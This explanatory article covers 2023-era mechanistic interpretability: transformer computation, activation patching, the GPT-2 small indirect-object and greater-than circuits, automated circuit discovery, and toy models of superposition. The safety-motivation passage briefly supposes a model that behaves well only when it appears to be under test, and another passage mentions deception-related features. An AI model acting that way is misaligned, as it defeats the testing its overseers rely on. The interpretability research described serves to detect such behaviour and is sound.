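# The scale gap between 2023 mechanistic interpretability and frontier models like GPT-4

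## GPT-4 and the study of how language models work inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts carry out. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers, and around 2021 some of the same researchers turned to language models. They had explained only small parts of very small language models when OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). GPT-4 was the leading frontier model of that year, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size.

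The best explanations then available were of much smaller models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 OpenAI model, picks the right name to finish one kind of sentence. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, and to the researchers' knowledge this was the largest end-to-end attempt at such an explanation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studied toy models with at most two layers of attention and no MLP layers. GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-3.5, already had 96 layers. Researchers could therefore explain only parts of networks several generations older than GPT-4, and it was an open question whether they could catch up while models kept growing.

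### How a transformer predicts a word

GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 are all transformers, a type of neural network that takes in a text and outputs a probability for every possible next word. How a transformer processes a text depends on its parameters, the numbers that describe the connections inside the network. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Training, rather than a person, determines their values. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, training starts from random parameters and has the model guess the next word trillions of times, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely.

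A good model continues the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) made the Space Needle a stock example in the field, and the example is short enough to follow from start to finish.

First the model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here there are nine, because "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le". The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, its embedding. In small models the list has hundreds of entries, in large ones it can have tens of thousands. From here on each of the nine positions carries its own list, and every layer adds something to it:

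$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

In this formula, $x^{(l)}$ is the list at one position after layer $l$, $a^{(l)}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m^{(l)}$ is what its MLP adds. Elhage and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to later layers through it, but it does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

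Attention heads move information from earlier positions to later ones. For position $i$, a head computes

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ add up to one and determine how much the head reads from each position up to and including $i$. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what information it reads and in what form it writes that information to the output. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separate, so researchers can study where a head attends separately from what it copies. In the example, the position of "le" is the first at which heads can combine the whole name "Space Needle", because a transformer of this type never draws on later tokens.

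The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies that position's list of numbers by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "neuron" only for the numbers that come out of the non-linear function. It describes each neuron as detecting a pattern in the incoming list and adding a fixed list of numbers to the stream, in a larger amount the better the incoming list matches the pattern.

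After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final token, "of", into a score (a logit) for each token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the example in which "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.

None of this explains how a model recalls a fact, such as where the Space Needle is. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), released a month after GPT-4, describes three steps in the largest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. First, MLPs in the early layers add facts about the subject at the last token of its name. When the researchers converted the residual stream for "Iron Man" into vocabulary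 scores at layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Next, information about the relation (for the Space Needle, "is in the city of") reaches the final token. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching fact from the subject's representation.

The last step does more than copy. Just before it, the right answer ranked about thousandth on average among the tokens that the subject's list favoured, and the attention output then put it first. Geva and colleagues saw this in 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries; in the rest, the attention output never put the answer first. Not all transformers recall facts this way. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models, but found that early attention mattered more in models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

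### Features, circuits and experiments on them

An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a component produces on a given input, such as the list at "le" after layer 15. Activations change with the input, while parameters stay the same. Researchers with access to a model can read every parameter and activation, but this explains very little because the numbers are unlabeled.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction, following *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which defined it as a linear combination of the neurons in a layer. "Pet" would then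 correspond to a pattern of activation across many neurons, and the more of that pattern is present, the more strongly the network represents "pet". Features often have no neuron of their own, and the superposition hypothesis is an attempt to explain why.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce one behaviour. Olah and colleagues found one in an image classifier, where detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. The components of their circuits were features. Later work on language models, including that of Wang and colleagues, mostly used whole attention heads as components, which gives a coarser description.

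Researchers can test whether a component belongs to a circuit by ablating it, which means removing its contribution or replacing it with an average, and seeing what changes. Geva and colleagues, for example, set the output of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at the last token of the subject's name. The share of subject-related words among the model's top 50 tokens at that position fell by about 88%. Zeroing the attention layers in the same way reduced it by less than 30%. This difference is their main evidence that the MLPs supply the facts. However, zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on a typical level of input. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results and instead used each component's average over similar sentences.

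Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test what it causes. Meng and colleagues did it in three runs. In the clean run the model reads the sentence normally and the researchers store every activation. In the corrupted run they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model loses the answer: in the example of Hase and colleagues the probability of "Seattle" drops from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run repeats the corrupted one except that a single stored activation goes back in at a chosen layer and token. If "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information that matters for the answer. The measure is a plain difference,

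$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements in the largest GPT-2 model. Restoring one activation, the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6.

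Researchers can also corrupt the model's answer with a second prompt instead of noise. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, takes an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that the technique has several names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

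Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a component, while patching tests whether restoring the component in a corrupted run is enough to bring the behaviour back, at least in part. Both kinds of result are easy to over-interpret. Hase and colleagues found that patching was a poor guide to where to edit GPT-J's parameters to change a fact. Across 652 facts that the model could reproduce, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the patching results raised that to 94.8%.

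Patching one place at a time also misses effects that need two places to change together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports that, in an idealised case where a simple matrix operation links the places, the method cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of the class of interactions under study when there are two places, and 71.4% when there are five.

### Explanation, testing and self-report

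Elhage and colleagues compared their aim to turning a compiled program's machine instructions back into source code that people can read. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network more practically, as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. They divide the work into breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. The field has loose boundaries. Other researchers had studied the insides of networks before anyone used the word "mechanistic", and Rai and colleagues apply the term to any work that describes a model's internals.

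The usual alternative is to test outputs, which Quanta Magazine likens to behavioural psychology. GPT-4's exam results are evidence of this kind, and much of the safety work on it also relied on testing outputs. In its announcement, quoted that day by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), OpenAI said it had spent six months adjusting the model using lessons from adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Tests show what a model does on the inputs tried, but they may not reveal how it does it, which determines how it behaves on other inputs. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model can do well when tested on anglers' photographs but fail to identify a fish in the sea.

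Asking a model why it gave an answer is no substitute for studying its internals. The same next-word process produces both the answer and the explanation, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer. A model can give a textbook reason for a result it reached another way. Checking whether the reason is true requires comparing it with what happened inside the model.

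People worried about AI risk wanted that comparison for GPT-4 because it was the most capable model in public use, and OpenAI wrote that its capabilities and limitations "create significant and novel safety challenges". OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's overall accuracy at guessing the next word from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but it said that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that users and developers keep discovering unknown abilities, some of them harmful, years after a model is trained. Tests would also fail to catch a model that behaved well only when it appeared to be under test. With a readable account of the mechanism, researchers might detect such a model and foresee dangers in its successors. Outsiders could send GPT-4 prompts but could not inspect its parameters or activations, so any such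 account had to come from OpenAI or from people to whom it gave access.

Researchers disagreed about whether and how the gap between GPT-2 small and GPT-4 could be closed. Some saw an engineering problem that better tools and more computing power would solve, and Wang and colleagues presented their result as evidence that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible. Others thought the gap would not close, because explanations of narrow behaviours in small models would not carry over to large models or to the problems that matter for safety. A third group expected that AI models would have to do the analysis, because frontier models were far too large for people to examine by hand.

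## Circuits found in GPT-2 small

In November 2022, Wang and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification. They chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one left.

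They generated test sentences from 15 templates, using 100 first names and a short list of places and objects, all one token long. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", and the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. However, the right name's probability averaged only 49%, so about half of the probability went to words other than the two names. The logit difference doesn't take those words into account.

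### From the repeated name to the answer

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each layer, and the circuit uses 26 of them. The usual label for a head gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is a head in the tenth layer. The 26 heads fall into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" |
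| Duplicate Token Heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction Heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and write a similar signal |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Reduce the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
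| Negative Name Mover Heads | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover Heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Replace the Name Mover Heads if someone ablates them |

The computation starts at the second "John", where the model detects the repetition in two ways. Duplicate Token Heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction Heads attend to the token after it, "went", by matching information about "John" that Previous Token Heads have copied there. Researchers already knew induction heads from toy models, where they continue repeated sequences by raising the probability of B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John", not as the prediction of "went" that the toy models would suggest, and Wang and colleagues did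 not work out how.

Next, the S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the final token, "to". A head computes its attention weights by comparing a query, which it derives from the current position, with a key from each position it can read. The S-Inhibition Heads change the queries of the Name Mover Heads so that these attend less to "John". They do so with two signals, one about the name itself and one about where it first occurred. To separate the two, the researchers patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with other names or a different name order. A simple sum fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

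$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is defined the same way for the name signal, except that it is 0 if the signal is for an unrelated name. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal. With both signals reversed, the model favored "John" almost as strongly as it normally favors "Mary".

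Finally, the Name Mover Heads copy the name they attend to into the output. On average, 0.59 of their attention goes to the correct name. The Negative Name Mover Heads work against them. Wang and colleagues speculated that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

### Path patching and the backup heads

The researchers found the heads in the opposite order, starting from the output and working back. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output for everything downstream, so it cannot show which later component made the difference. Their new technique, path patching, changes only what one component sends to chosen receivers. For each test sentence they wrote a second one with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats and neither name is the obvious answer. They then tested each head in three steps:

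1. Run the model on both sentences and store all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the head's output taken from the second sentence and every other head held at its original output. Record what the receiver now gets.
3. Run the original sentence once more with only the receiver's input changed to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

A large drop in the logit difference means the head matters to the task through that connection. With the final output as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 caused large drops, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. To check that the first three, called Name Mover Heads, copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the representations of many names by each head's output matrix. The same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.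 They then made the Name Mover Heads' queries the receiver, found the S-Inhibition Heads, and repeated the process until they reached the Previous Token Heads.

The researchers found the last class of heads through ablation. They expected the model to fail when they ablated all three Name Mover Heads, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the researchers named the eight with the largest effect Backup Name Mover Heads. They suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. The redundancy makes ablation results harder to interpret, because a component can be important even if the model does well without it.

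### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of whether a circuit $C$ explains what the full model $M$ does. All three use $F$, the average logit difference after mean-ablating every attention head outside the circuit and leaving the MLPs in place.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small. It was 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56.

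Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same parts. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. This guards against a circuit that includes one of two redundant mechanisms and omits the other. There are far too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search that built up the worst subset head by head found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence). The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of this test, and the researchers could not make sense of most of the subsets that broke it.

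Minimality requires every head in the circuit to be needed. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ after $K$ noticeably changes the logit difference. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Faithfulness was the weakest of the three tests. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, differed from the full model by only 0.1, a better score than the 26-head circuit's. Random ablations then showed that the simpler circuit was clearly less complete.

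The researchers also tried to use the circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that duplicate detection matters, although the researchers conceded that someone could have found such examples without the circuit. The three-step procedure also doesn't explain why the model still preferred the right name in most of the sentences where both names repeat, because it gives no answer in that case.

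"Interpretability in the Wild" also leaves unexplained why the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" and what the MLPs contribute. The model could still do the task after losing any single MLP except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, found a similarly small set of heads acting on the output, but some of them did not attend to either name.

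### The greater-than circuit

The MLPs had a larger role in the next circuit. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 32. They used one template with 120 nouns and left out years that GPT-2 stores as a single token, such as 1700, so the answer was always one two-digit token. Their measure was the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones:

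$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

Here $YY$ stands for the last two digits of the start year. The full model scored 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. The path patching experiments replaced the start year with one ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours any year after 01, so the model accepts invalid years.

The circuit has seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11. The heads attend to the start year and copy it to the final token. The MLPs of layers 9, 10 and 11 then raise the probability of later years, while the MLP of layer 8 works mainly through the other three. When only the circuit's connections carried the real start year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original. Swapping the inputs gave a score of −36.6%, meaning that the model assigned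 more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

Hanna and colleagues also examined the 3,072 neurons of the layer 10 MLP. Most had almost no effect on the task, and no single neuron computed greater-than, but the ten most important together gave a rough version of it. How the MLPs do the comparison remained unclear. The model's internal representations put the years in numerical order, a possible explanation, but removing the dimensions that showed this order hardly changed the results.

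The circuit also worked on some other prompts. It recovered 88.9% of performance on price ranges, but only 67.8% on a list of rising numbers, where the model used an extra MLP and two extra heads. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model wrongly predicted years after 32, using the same circuit. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it wrongly repeated 32, using different components. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism is more than memorisation of particular answers but less than a general understanding of numbers.

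### Automating the search

Researchers had found both circuits through long series of manual experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) divided this work into three steps: choose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decide which units to treat as the model's parts, and patch repeatedly until only the parts that matter are left. The paper's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step. People still have to work out what the remaining parts do.

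ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge is a connection from one component's output to a later component's input. The algorithm starts at the output and works back, testing one edge at a time. It replaces what passes along the edge with the activation from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge for good if

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

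$G$ is the full model, $H$ is the graph so far, and $H_{\text{new}}$ is $H$ without the edge. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much two sets of predictions differ and is zero when they are identical. The threshold $\tau$ sets how much removing an edge may increase the divergence, so a higher value gives a smaller circuit.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that people had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On indirect object identification, it found nine of the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, and no others. With a lower threshold it kept 443 edges, which included the Negative Name Mover Heads but also many heads that the original study had not mentioned. Some of these may be ACDC's errors and others may be heads that the original study missed,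 since, as Conmy and colleagues pointed out, a circuit found by hand is not a fully reliable standard. They also found that the results depended heavily on the choice of measure and settings, and that the method tends to miss components that harm performance.

ACDC did not reach models with billions of parameters because it needs a separate run of the model for every edge. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) gives the same reason for ACDC's poor scaling. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports 3.88 million edges in the code-writing model CodeLlama-13B. The search would take over a hundred times as many runs as in GPT-2 small, each through a model over a hundred times larger. Even in GPT-2 small, ACDC took more than five hours on one high-end GPU with 200 example sentences, and more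 than eleven hours with 400.

Bhaskar and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting all the edges at once. Their method, Edge Pruning, gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, to push most weights to zero while keeping the output close to the full model's. It took 51 minutes with 100,000 sentences. On a more varied version of the indirect object task, with 30 templates, it found a circuit as faithful as ACDC's with 2.65 times fewer edges. The predictions of ACDC's smaller circuits on this version were further from the model's than a random choice between the two names would be.

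Edge Pruning, run on 32 GPUs, also found a circuit in CodeLlama-13B that evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and True". The circuit had 1,041 edges and was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model. The researchers interpreted only a small region of it. Finding a circuit in a model this large had become practical, but explaining one by hand was still very difficult.

### Later tests of the indirect object circuit

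The indirect object circuit became the most studied circuit in any language model, but its 87% faithfulness score depends on how it is measured. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes, such as ablating edges instead of whole heads, or using activations from a single other sentence instead of an average. Some versions gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below zero. The median score was well over 100% for the version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates edges at specific tokens.

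Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. This is a more serious problem than the choice of ablation, because an explanation of how the model completes a sentence should hold for most individual sentences. They recommended that researchers report the worst case as well as the average.

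*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the original circuit does better than the full model on sentences that repeat both names. This is because the circuit's definition lets only the second "John" send information to the Duplicate Token Heads, while ablation removes the signal from the second "Mary" that could interfere. The full model does receive that signal. On these sentences, it reuses every component of the original circuit, with ten more edges from the second "Mary". The components that Wang and colleagues found were therefore more general than their account of how information flows between them.

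The most recent study, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026), looked at sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The model gave the right name in 79.7% of 300 prompts. The study required the right name to be the first word the model produced, so a continuation such as "the" would count as a failure even if the model ranked "Mary" far above "John". The result is consistent with the earlier figure of 99.3%, which measures how often the right name scored higher than the other one.

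Most of the failures were on prompts in which someone hands over "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 such prompts, but on only 19 of the other 255. To look for a cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Of its 24,576 features, the one most strongly linked to failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was on average 56 times as active in failed prompts as in successful ones, which suggested that the wrong sense of "keys" was disrupting the circuit.

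Further tests did not support that explanation. Removing the feature from the "keys" prompts did not improve accuracy, which fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. A simple classifier predicted failures about as well from the raw activations as from the top 100 features. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the study with five random sets of prompts, the model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts every time, but this feature ranked first in only one of the five. The effect of the word is real, but its cause is still unknown and may lie in several features or in an earlier layer, which the researchers did not test.

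A weakness like this could go unnoticed for years because the original study measured only which of two names scored higher, and its mean ablation kept whatever the sentences of a template had in common, including the fact that a name comes next. The circuit therefore explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names once it is about to produce one, in sentences built from 15 templates with one-word answers. The greater-than circuit is just as narrow, with one template and a two-digit answer. Conmy and colleagues wrote that explaining a language model's behaviour on all its inputs was intractable, which is why researchers studied one task at a time.

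## Toy models and why single neurons were hard to read

Researchers understood the attention heads of GPT-2 small much better than its MLPs, even though MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in transformers of this type (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*). The obvious approach of reading an MLP one neuron at a time is hard because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. It works for monosemantic neurons, which each respond to a single thing.

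Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They ruled out a subtle property shared by cats and cars, because images designed to strongly activate the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 result by Geva and others that neurons in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

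In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) estimated how many neurons a person could quickly interpret. They spent one or two minutes per neuron on the passages that activated it most strongly, looking for a single theme that covered at least 80% of those activations. In ordinary transformers, they found one for only about 35% of neurons. Some of the rest may have had a single meaning that was too hard to spot in two minutes.

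When a polysemantic neuron is active, its activation doesn't reveal which of its meanings is present. Connections between such neurons are also ambiguous. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if two neurons with five meanings each are connected, that one connection represents 25 connections between meanings, which can't be considered separately. Reading a large model neuron by neuron would therefore fail even if someone had time to examine them all.

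The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. A space with $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $m$. A network could give each feature one of these directions, though the features would interfere with one another somewhat. Most features would then be spread over several neurons, each of which would usually help represent other features too.

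### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, which makes the hypothesis hard to test there. In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which they trained very small networks on artificial data with known features. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. The network compresses it to a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original:

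$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. The bias $b$ is a list of constants that the network learns, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero.

The researchers varied two properties of the features. The sparsity $S$ is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input; otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Real features are often very sparse, since most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King, for example. The importance $I_i$ determines how much errors on feature $i$ count in the loss, which training minimises:

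$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

For a version of the network without ReLU, earlier mathematical work gives a simpler expression:

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second measures the interference between them and grows as their directions overlap. In this linear version, the interference always adds at least as much to the loss as representing an extra feature removes. The network therefore keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the others.

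### Five features in two dimensions

With ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

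The cost of the pentagon is easy to calculate in an idealised case, with five directions of length 1, equal importance and $b = 0$. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so they overlap by $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$. Directions two steps apart overlap by $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, then

$$W^T W x \approx (1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

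ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, leaving the correct value for feature 1 and two weak false readings, with a total squared error of 0.19. Dropping feature 1 would have given an error of 1. Without ReLU, the pentagon's error would be 1.5, worse than dropping the feature.

The error depends on which features are active together:

| Active features (each with value 1) | Reconstruction of features 1 to 5 | Squared error |
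|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 1.69 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |

When features 1 and 3 are active, the network mostly loses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. When all five are active, their directions cancel completely. These errors matter little if they are rare. With five independent features at 90% sparsity, no feature is active on 59% of inputs, exactly one on 33%, and two or more on 8%. At 99% sparsity, two or more are active on only 0.1% of inputs.

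The network can also use the bias to reduce the false readings. With $b = -0.1$ for every feature and directions about 5% longer, feature 1 still comes out as 1, while each false reading falls from 0.31 to 0.24. But weak activations of a real feature then come out too low.

### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

The networks switched abruptly from dropping features to overlapping them. Elhage and colleagues showed this with two features and a single dimension, where a network can keep either feature alone or store both as opposites, at $+1$ and $-1$. They trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and relative feature importance. The best solution jumped from one arrangement to another, as their calculations had predicted. In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features overlapped first, and the most important ones overlapped only at higher sparsity.

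They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

$$\text{fraction for feature } i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_k (W_k \cdot W_i)^2}$$

The sum includes feature $i$ itself, so a feature scores 1 if it overlaps with no others. For the pentagon above, the formula gives 2/5, or two dimensions shared among five features. Elhage and colleagues found that the measured values clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedrons), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which have eight corners in three dimensions), rather than spreading evenly between 0 and 1. Arranging the features resembles a known problem in physics and chemistry, in which electrons on a sphere push each other as far apart as possible.

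Unequal features distorted these shapes. When one feature in a pentagon became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution was to drop it and rearrange the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. The researchers suspected that the neat geometry was at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

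In these networks $h$ has no meaningful neurons, because rotating all the directions together doesn't change the output. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer and had the network compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so the network could do this for only 20 features. When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron served one feature. A few slightly polysemantic neurons appeared at 10%, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic. At levels in between, some neurons served one feature and others served several, and the most important features tended to have their own neurons. Networks could therefore compute with overlapping features as well as store them.

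Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of the basic results. The Redwood researchers also found that the conditions for overlap changed considerably with the activation function, which was ReLU in the original networks.

### Three ways to deal with superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted a way to list every feature in a model. With such a list, researchers might be able to show that features related to deception play no part in certain circuits, something that testing outputs cannot establish. The paper proposed three approaches:

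1. Train models that have no superposition.
2. Train models normally and search for the overlapping directions afterwards.
3. Train models with less superposition, so that the search is easier.

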